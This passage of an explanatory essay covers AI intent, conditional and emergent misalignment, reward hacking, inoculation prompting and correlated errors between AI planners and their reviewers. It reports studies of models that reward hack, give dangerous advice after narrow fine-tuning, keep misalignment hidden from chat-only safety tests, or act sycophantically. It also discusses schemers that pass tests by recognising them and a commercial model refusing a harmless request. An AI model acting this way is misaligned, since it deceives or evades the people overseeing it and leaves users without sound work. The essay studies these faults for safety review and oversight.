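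Other legal scholars would keep some version of the question. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They apply these factors to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. They argue that a court can attribute intent to an AI system without making it a legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, responsibility would fall on identifiable people or institutions, such as developers and users.

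### A testable definition of intention

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start from a simple idea. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so growth is what she intends. More formally, suppose an agent follows policy π when it could have followed π′. It intends to cause an outcome *O* if

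expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with *O* fixed as it would be under π

and if no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy the inequality. Utility here means whatever the agent is trying to maximise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dam planner values only approval. A plan that omits internal erosion has a 90% chance of approval, and a complete plan has a 60% chance. If the complete plan also had a 90% chance, the planner would have no reason to leave anything out, so it intended to win approval. If the complete plan instead had the same risk of collapse as the plan with the omission, its chance of approval would still be only 60%. The planner would still prefer the omission, so it did not intend the collapse.

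This result holds even if the planner was certain the dam would collapse. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Under their definition, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. The definition therefore covers purpose but not knowledge, the next grade of fault down. This is a serious gap for a reviewer, because a planner that foresees deaths and proceeds is hardly safer than one that intends them.

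A planner's utility is usually unknown, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They applied it to an earlier experiment with an AI agent trained on a video game where the goal was to collect a coin at the far end of each level. When the coin appeared right in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. In another case, GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get an ambulance sent.

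To test the dam planner, the reviewer could tell it that she will approve the plan whatever it contains. If the new plan covers internal erosion, getting approval was probably part of the planner's reason for omitting it before. If the new plan still omits it, getting approval was not a sufficient reason by itself. She would need to rerun the planner under controlled changes, many times if its plans vary, and the planner would have to believe her. She would also have to guess which outcomes to test, because checking every combination is infeasible.

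Even then, the guarantee may change more than she meant it to. GPT-4 translated a set of instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to know already how to make it, probably because the added claim made the request look more dangerous. A naive reading of the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Similarly, a promise of approval could lead the planner to do less work by suggesting that nobody will read the plan.

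The behavioural version also applies to many systems. A thermostat stops heating when the room is certain to stay warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition is broad, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents. A planner that omits internal erosion out of habit might show no intent under the test for any outcome the reviewer tries, but its plan would be as dangerous as if the omission were intended.

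### Blaming the planner and setting the care its users owe

Legal fault determines how much blame a wrongdoer deserves and how much care people must take to avoid harming others. These two questions concern the same person when a human designer produces a flaw, but different parties when an AI planner does, because the planner itself had no duty of care.

A reviewer deciding whether to accept an AI's plan for a dam needs to know which flaws are foreseeable, how much harm they could do and what checks a careful person would make. None of this depends on whether the AI deserves blame. Evidence about its intentions can still help her predict its future behaviour, especially whether its flaws will appear in different places when she changes the review.

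Developers may also need an account of an AI system's mental states so that the system can follow the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents will be increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if people did them, and proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Many of those laws depend on intent or knowledge, so an agent can't follow them unless somebody decides what "intent" and "knowledge" mean for an AI agent.

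When harm occurs, the people around the planner are still the ones a court can hold to account. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all held legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom courts could question, prosecute and replace. AI agents can act without any such person being identifiable, and Rajagopalan argues that making the agents legal persons would not solve this. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

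Evidence about a planner can also raise its users' degree of fault. A firm that has never considered whether its planner omits failure modes may be negligent. If the firm's own tests show that the planner often leaves out internal erosion, and the firm still builds from the plans without an independent check, it is consciously taking the risk and may be reckless. If its managers strongly suspect the problem and cancel the tests to avoid confirming it, they come close to what Pentalpha did with its lawyer.

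## Planners that are misaligned only in some contexts

A firm can test its planner carefully and still miss a serious fault if the fault appears only in work unlike the tests. *Conditional misalignment* is misbehaviour that appears only when the context has certain features, such as a particular subject, format or phrase in the instructions. A planner with this fault could be trustworthy on clinic layouts but dangerous on security plans. The chatbot that gave harmful advice only to easily led users had the same kind of fault.

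Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner writes 90 routine plans and 10 security plans a year. Each routine plan has a 1% chance of being flawed, and each security plan has a 40% chance. The firm can expect 0.9 + 4 = 4.9 flawed plans out of 100, an average risk of 4.9%. That average is nearly five times the risk for a routine plan and about an eighth of the risk for a security plan. A reviewer who checks ten plans at random will see no security plans about a third of the time. If half of next year's plans concern security, the average will rise to 20.5%, and the planner will seem to have become much worse even though it hasn't changed.

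### From insecure code to bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training finished models further on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to many others *emergent misalignment*. The misalignment depended on context from the start. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

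In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack could have a similar effect. They told models about some reward hacks, either in the models' instructions or through invented documents, and trained them on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the hacks worked. The models learned to hack and also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Safety training with RLHF on chat-like prompts then removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests. But on some agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks instead of just answering, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained, which a developer who tested only in chat would have missed.

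Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of AISI rebuilt the experiment with open models. The models reliably learned to reward hack when their instructions described the hacks, but the wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. Two models also became more misaligned from training on the invented documents, before any reward hacking, an effect the Anthropic team had not found.

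One of the most misaligned models in the replication shows how an average can mislead. Its misalignment score averaged 12.8% over six tests, but it scored 65% on a test of whether it would frame a colleague and between 0% and 5.5% on the other five.

### Permission as a remedy

In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model during training that a bad behaviour is permitted or wanted, then leave that instruction out when they deploy the model. For example, the instruction may say that reward hacking is fine on these coding tasks. Learning to hack with permission is less likely to make the model break rules in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), an early paper on the method, suggests that the instruction brings what the model would have done anyway closer to what the training examples show. But it also warns that the model may learn to show the bad behaviour only after a cue, rather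 than stop altogether.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% and said that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. They ran their tests without the inoculation prompt, so these figures don't show how the models would have behaved with it.

### Bringing the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts to make the bad behaviour acceptable. They asked the trained models open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without cues that resembled the training data.

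| Remedy | Model and bad examples | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in good examples of the same kind | GPT-4o, with 20% poisonous fish recipes among safe recipes | A mention of fishing, seafood or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| Mix in good examples of another kind | GPT-4o, with 20% insecure code among ordinary chats | A request to format the answer as a piece of Python code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
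| Train on good examples afterwards | GPT-4o, with insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | The same request | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Say the insecure code is for teaching | GPT-4.1, with insecure code | A statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Add an inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1, with 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography among 3,000 ordinary examples | The inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

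These results vary too much for one verdict on all three remedies. Mixing in ordinary chats hid the problem so well that GPT-4o seemed almost entirely well behaved without the cue, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. Training on good examples afterwards came close to solving the problem, with only 0.41% of answers misaligned. GPT-4o also showed little sign of the teaching effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned after the cue. The remedies often reduced misbehaviour even with the cue present, so they may still be worth using.

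The cues that undid inoculation were hard to predict. In one experiment, a model learned to write insecure code under an inoculation prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers after harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained to write secure code.

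In the Hitler experiment, the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most models trained with this prompt almost never gave their name as Hitler when it was absent, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. When the prompt was present, these inoculated models gave that name nearly every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also made them do so at a substantial rate. Told to be funny when role-playing, copies that differed only in the randomness in their training gave the name between 0% and 90% of the time. When the researchers inoculated with a different prompt, only instructions very close to it triggered the behavior.

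A rule against a fault could therefore conceivably trigger that fault if the rule resembles an instruction from training. This is unlikely to be common, since a one-sentence ban stopped nearly all the cheating in Ghosh's tests.

Anthropic may have had better results with inoculation because its models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two factors separately on models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, the inoculation prompt brought back misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect.

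For another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning. It still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers that followed it, so the reasoning text probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

Later work found the same weakness in a variant of inoculation applied earlier in training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation used an invented word, and cues containing it raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to as much as 0.51. Negating the prompt often failed to prevent this. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that giving the inoculation prompt to only some of the training examples, and neutral prompts to the rest, reduced unwanted behaviour on average across six experiments, though not in all of them.

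### A shortcut in the training data

Suppose every security plan in a planner's training data leaves out the alarm system, and every routine plan is sound. The planner could learn to leave out alarms, or it could learn to write bad plans whenever the text mentions security. Both lessons fit the data equally well, and adding more sound routine plans would not change that, because none of those plans mention security.

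Mai and Kaczér (2026) argue in *ContextLift* that conditional misalignment is a shortcut of this kind. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on bad advice about security, law or medicine, mixed with general safety examples, and then asked it unrelated questions. The cue was one sentence describing the user's situation in the relevant field, without any request.

Their remedy, ContextLift, copies such sentences from the training prompts and adds them to some of the safety examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. Training then pairs the context with good behaviour as well as bad.

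| Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety examples, no cue | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| General safety examples, with the cue | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| ContextLift, with the cue | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Sentences from everyday conversations produced about three-quarters of this improvement, so the model seems to have needed practice at separating a person's situation from their request. Sentences from the relevant field produced further improvement.

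ContextLift stops the bad behaviour from spreading but does not remove its source. When users asked for advice in the field itself, the model's answers were still misaligned at least 93% of the time. A security planner repaired this way would stop giving bad answers to other questions that mention security, but its security plans would be as bad as before.

Whether a prompt triggers the shortcut may depend more on how the model represents the prompt internally than on its exact words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activity that different prompts produce before the model answers. The closer a prompt's activity was to that of the inoculation prompt, the more strongly it tended to bring back the suppressed behaviour. Similarity in activity predicted this effect better than similarity in text did. Developers could use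 such measurements to choose which prompts to test, but only if they have access to the model's internals and know which inoculation prompt it received.

### Good examples, wrong setting

Removing all bad examples from the training data would not prevent every fault of this kind. If a planner learns from sound warehouse plans that side doors should be locked at night, it might also lock them in a clinic where patients are asleep.

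Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues call this *context confusion* in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026). They trained four small models on about 1,000 examples of behaviour that was appropriate in one setting, then asked them questions about a setting where it wasn't. Each range in the table covers the four models.

| Appropriate behaviour in training | Subject of the test | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
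|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equality between men and women | 0.6% to 3.4% | 29.2% to 51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of app users and others | 0.2% to 2.4% | 11.9% to 31.2% |
| Describing risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3% to 25.8% | 17.0% to 31.4% |

The models barely changed on broad tests of alignment, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem. General safety examples did not reliably help with privacy, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. Just 50 good examples about privacy brought the rate back to normal, but it is hard to know in advance which examples a model needs.

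Bakman and colleagues found that the models represented the training and test questions similarly, so training also changed how they processed the test questions. Reducing this similarity during training lowered misalignment in most cases. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause.

The researchers had made the test questions resemble the training examples, which made confusion more likely. They also looked for the effect in Dolly, an existing public dataset. They selected 391 harmless examples that involved choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these increased unfair answers about groups of people, such as job applicants, more than training on 391 random examples from Dolly did. This makes it more plausible that context confusion happens by accident,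 although the researchers still had to select the examples.

### Training a model to agree with itself

If a planner behaves well in one context and badly in another, an obvious remedy is to train it to behave the same way in both. *Consistency training* encourages a model to give similar outputs when the wording, the format or the sampling changes. It usually relies on the model's own answers, so people don't need to write correct ones.

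Consistency training risks making the model consistently bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to 108 models they had trained to have one of four faults.

| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in the data | 50% |
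| Sycophancy | 25% |

Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of agreement and praise, while reward hacks varied widely. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that isn't.

They also proved that keeping the highest-scoring of several answers increases misbehaviour when higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and decreases it when they are less likely to be. This closely matches the earlier example of choosing the best-looking plan. In most of their experiments, however, the scores barely predicted misbehaviour. Training a model on a single answer of its own, with no selection, reduced reward hacking about as well as selection did and didn't increase sycophancy. Selection therefore seems to explain the rise in sycophancy better than it explains the improvements.

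The increase in sycophancy was largest in models without ordinary assistant training and nearly absent in models that had it. The starting behaviour also matters, since earlier researchers used two of the same methods to reduce sycophancy in models that were usually not sycophantic. We can't tell from these results what would happen to the planner with the 1% and 40% flaw rates. Its developer could not assume that its security plans would become as good as its routine ones, because the bad habits might spread to the routine plans instead.

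### Persona, habit or goal

People describe the cause of such behaviour in different ways, and each description makes a different prediction about the planner's next security plan.

The *persona* explanation is that the cue brings out a different character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete an account this is. If a persona is responsible, the misbehaviour should be broad. A planner that leaves alarms out of security plans might also misstate their costs and lie about its sources, so a reviewer who found one of these flaws should distrust the whole plan. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained fit this description, because the cue produced harmful advice, extreme opinions and deception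 on many subjects.

A *habit* is narrower. If the planner has only learned to leave out alarms when it sees certain words, the rest of the plan may be sound. Context confusion looks more like a habit. In the models Bakman and colleagues studied, misbehaviour mostly stayed within one subject, and the internal patterns linked to it were almost unrelated from one subject to the next. They concluded that no single "evilness" was behind the misbehaviour.

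The claim that the planner has a *goal* is stronger than either of these. It implies that the planner is trying to bring about some outcome, such as easy access to the building, so if checks on alarms became stricter, it might plan weak locks or leave gaps in the guard rota instead. None of these experiments looked for such a shift, so they provide little evidence about goals. High flaw rates in security plans would not show whether the planner has one either, since a planner with a goal might misbehave only where that serves it.

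Conditional misalignment can also look like scheming. A schemer may pass a safety test because it recognises the test, while a conditionally misaligned planner may pass because the test lacks the cue that triggers its bad behaviour. Adding the cue should expose that behaviour, but a schemer that still recognised the test would pass again.

There is slightly more evidence about awareness. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vaugrante and colleagues in which emergently misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and the ratings fell after corrective training. A model may therefore represent something about its general character, but this doesn't show that it recognises a specific flaw in a plan.

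### From built models to deployed ones

Most of this evidence comes from *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it. Golechha and colleagues suggest judging a model organism partly by whether its fault could plausibly arise in the same way in a real system. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models do fairly well on this test because they learned to hack on a real company's training tasks. A model trained on thousands of examples of bad medical advice does much worse, since few developers would use such data on purpose.

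These experiments are good evidence that a remedy can hide a fault, because one clear case is enough to show that. But the researchers chose the bad examples, their share of the data, and the cues, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found related behaviour in commercial models that nobody had built to misbehave. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and gave the correct answer as 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request, apparently because it contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". Developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and Murray and colleagues argue that models also learn accidental patterns in these collections. They traced several such failures to specific patterns in the fully published training data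 of Tülu 3, an open model.

These failures are much milder than emergent misalignment, and they come from models that companies have since replaced. The researchers found them with an automated search designed for that purpose, so the results don't show how common such failures are in normal use. But many of the failures still occurred when the wording changed slightly, so they were more than isolated accidents. They suggest that commercial models learn to tie behaviour to incidental features of a prompt, even if the behaviour is usually harmless.

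A firm that buys a planner normally can't inspect the training data, so it is unlikely to guess every cue. Finding no flaws with the cues it tries doesn't rule out other cues, as Mai and Kaczér point out about their own tests. But the firm knows its own work, so it could run the planner on past security projects, using its usual templates and instructions, and record the results separately from those for routine plans. If it tested ten such plans and could recognise the flaws, it would have less than a 1% chance of finding none from a planner with a 40% flaw rate.

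## Measuring whether errors fall in reviewers' blind spots

A firm that records its planner's flaws by type of work learns where the planner goes wrong. It also needs to know whether its reviewers miss flaws in the same places.

### The covariance identity

Divide a planner's work into cases, such as the separate calculations in a clinic plan. For a case *x*, let e(x) be the chance that the planner makes an error, and m(x) the chance that the reviewer would miss it. The chance that an error occurs and gets past her is then e(x) × m(x). Averaging over all cases gives

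average of (e × m) = (average of e) × (average of m) + Cov(e, m)

The last term, the *covariance*, is defined as the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so the formula is true by definition. The covariance measures clustering. It is positive if the planner tends to err where the reviewer tends to miss errors, and negative if the planner tends to err where she is good at catching them.

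Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of cases are plain and the engineer misses 10% of the errors in them. The other 10% are obscure, and she misses 80% of the errors in those. Her average miss rate is 17% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8). The table compares three planners that are each wrong in 10% of all cases.

| Where the planner errs | Error rate in plain cases | Error rate in obscure cases | Covariance, in percentage points | Cases with a missed error |
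|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in both | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.7% |
| Mostly in obscure cases | 2% | 82% | +5.0 | 6.7% |
| Only in plain cases | 11.1% | 0% | −0.7 | 1.0% |

The engineer misses about four times as many errors from the second planner as from the first, although the planners have the same average error rate and she is equally skilled in both cases. She can't find the difference by looking at averages, because if she treated all her cases as one kind, she would expect a missed-error rate of 1.7% from every planner. Even two categories may be too few, since some obscure cases could be much worse than others.

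The miss rates also have to hold for this planner's errors. An adversary might disguise errors in plain cases so well that the engineer misses more than the usual 10% of them.

### Independent programs that fail together

The formula grew out of research on *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently. If they did, two programs that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together only once in a million.

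Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this was unlikely, even if the teams never spoke to one another. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input *x*. Two teams working separately will both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + Var(θ)

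The variance, Var(θ), is the covariance of θ with itself. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that arises is equally difficult. If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

The effect can be large. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small made-up example in which a single program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but in the example they both fail 0.37% of the time. The second program therefore prevents only about a third of the first one's failures.

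Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. The covariance between difficulty under one method and difficulty under the other then replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative, so two different methods could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent, although it would not be safe to assume this in advance.

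A later model, from *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000), is closer to plan review. It gives each possible fault a probability of being present and a probability of escaping each detection method. The paper proves that applying the same method twice never works better than it would if the two applications missed faults independently, and works worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others.

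Suppose the city hires a second engineer with the same miss rates as the first. If errors are spread evenly, 7.3% of them will get past both engineers (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.8²), even if the two never discuss the plans. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 2.9% (17% × 17%). A hydrologist who found the obscure errors easy to spot would help much more than the second engineer.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

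The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked program.

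The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed together. Students who had never met made the same mistakes, so being taught in the same classroom can't explain the result.

Some of these mistakes came from common misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, but forgot one of the two possible angles.

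About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others, or that testing had removed the unusual faults and left the common ones. In the second explanation, selection raises the covariance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

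The experiment covered one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Extra versions can still help. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions, decided by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some of these groups were less reliable than some single versions, so using three versions doesn't guarantee that a particular system will be more reliable.

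The cost of writing several versions used to limit the method. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to produce.

### Planting known flaws

To estimate the covariance, the engineer has to learn about errors she missed. A colleague could, for example, plant known flaws in some plans and count how many she finds.

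Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose the colleague plants 50 plain flaws and 50 obscure ones. The engineer finds 45 of the plain flaws and 10 of the obscure ones, so her catch rates are 90% and 20%. She has also reviewed 1,000 cases from the planner that errs mostly in obscure cases, and found 16 errors of each kind. Dividing by the catch rates gives estimates of 18 plain errors (16 ÷ 0.9) and 80 obscure ones (16 ÷ 0.2). By these estimates, the planner made more than four times as many obscure errors as plain ones, even though she found equal numbers of each.

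Planting flaws works only if they are as hard to find as the planner's own. The colleague can plant only flaws he can think of, and if he shares the engineer's blind spots, he will leave out the ones that matter most. The engineer may also look harder when she knows some plans contain planted flaws. And somebody has to remove every planted flaw before construction starts.

Low catch rates also make the estimate very uncertain. Finding 10 of 50 planted flaws is consistent with a true catch rate of about 11% to 33%, so the 16 obscure errors she found could imply a total of about 50 to 145. If she had found none of the planted obscure flaws, she would have strong evidence of a blind spot but no way to estimate how many real errors were in it.

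### Comparing two reviewers

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many of a second catch have marks. *Capture-recapture* applies the same idea to errors. Two reviewers check the same plans without consulting each other, and the estimated total is

(errors found by the first × errors found by the second) ÷ errors found by both

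If the second reviewer finds half of the errors that the first one found, she probably finds about half of all the errors. This assumes that the reviewers' chances of finding an error are independent, which is false when some errors are hard for both of them.

Suppose the two engineers with the same miss rates each review 1,000 cases containing 100 errors. The table shows their average results for two of the planners.

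| Where the planner errs | Found by each engineer | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in both kinds of case | 83 | 73 | 94 | 100 |
| Mostly in obscure cases | 33 | 18 | 60 | 100 |

Capture-recapture is nearly right for the first planner but misses 40% of the second planner's errors. The engineers agree so often because they both find the obvious errors, which makes their review look more complete than it is. The method is therefore least accurate when errors cluster, which is when the firm most needs a good estimate.

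Applying the formula to plain and obscure errors separately would correct the estimate in this example. But an error that neither engineer could ever find would still not appear in the data, however finely they sorted the cases. Two reviewers with opposite strengths find few of the same errors, so the formula instead gives a total that is too high.

### Checking outcomes later

The third way is to carry out the plans and see which ones fail. A flood can expose an error that no reviewer would have noticed, so this method doesn't depend on anybody's blind spots.

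It is slow, however, and some errors seldom have visible effects. If a clinic's floor is too low and a flood has a 1% chance of reaching it each year, the chance that anyone will discover the error within ten years is only about 10%. Software failures can be even rarer. Littlewood and colleagues describe an analysis of large IBM systems in which the rarest faults, a third of those discovered, each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. They also calculate that a system would have to respond correctly about 4,600 times in a row to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in a thousand times. A firm may well have replaced its planner before it collects this much evidence.

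Outcomes are also hard to interpret. A wall may collapse because of the plan or because of the builder. Nobody builds the rejected plans, so the engineer can't learn from outcomes whether she was right to reject them. A firm that counts only the failures that appear within a year will undercount errors whose effects take longer to appear.

### Errors shared by AI models

Many firms will use an AI system to help review the planner's work, so it matters whether AI models tend to make the same errors. Counting how often two models agree is a misleading way to measure this, because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right on 81% of questions, so they will agree on at least that many.

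Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for this. In simplified form, it is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

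The researchers had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to difficult questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A firm therefore can't avoid the problem just by choosing a judge with a different name from the planner.

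Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among those with the same developer or underlying architecture. Part of this similarity may come from the tests, since accurate models could all pick the wrong answer that is closest to being right.

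More recent models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, built from five open models with two styles of prompt each, had an average error correlation (ρ) of 0.21. The researchers converted this into an effective number of independent judges:

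effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For ten judges this gives about 3.5, which measures how much independent information they provide. It doesn't mean that three or four judges would do as well as all ten.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, that correlation means both are wrong about 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if they were independent. Requiring the second judge to agree would therefore catch only about 40% of the first one's errors.

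Errors were much less correlated between leading models and weaker open ones, with an average correlation of about 0.07. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but didn't always improve the decisions. On the same set of questions, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven. On a set of safety questions, the mixed group did slightly better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

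Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Shared training is one possible reason, but the judges may also have read the marking rules too literally, or the human markers may have disagreed about the right answer.

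All these studies are relevant to clustering, but none directly measured the covariance between a planner's errors and its reviewer's misses. Most compared judges with other judges. A direct measurement would require a set of known errors that the planner made in its own work, and a record of which ones the reviewer accepted.

### The "Hot Mess" study

Another way to classify AI errors is by whether the same model repeats them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard statistical formula:

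error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right flood level is 5 metres. A planner that always answers 4 metres has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. One that answers 4 metres half the time and 6 metres the other half has no bias and a variance of 1. Both have an average squared error of 1, but only the first always errs in the same direction.

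The researchers defined *incoherence* as variance divided by total error. To measure it, they generally ran each model on each task at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety.

The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, but when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, though about as accurate. This comparison can't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason longer when it has already become confused.

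Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. On easy questions, their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

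Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. This conclusion warrants caution because incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even as bias and variance both fall and the model becomes safer. If squared bias fell from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance fell from 0.10 to 0.04, incoherence would rise from 50% to 80%. A highly incoherent model can also have enough bias to be dangerous.

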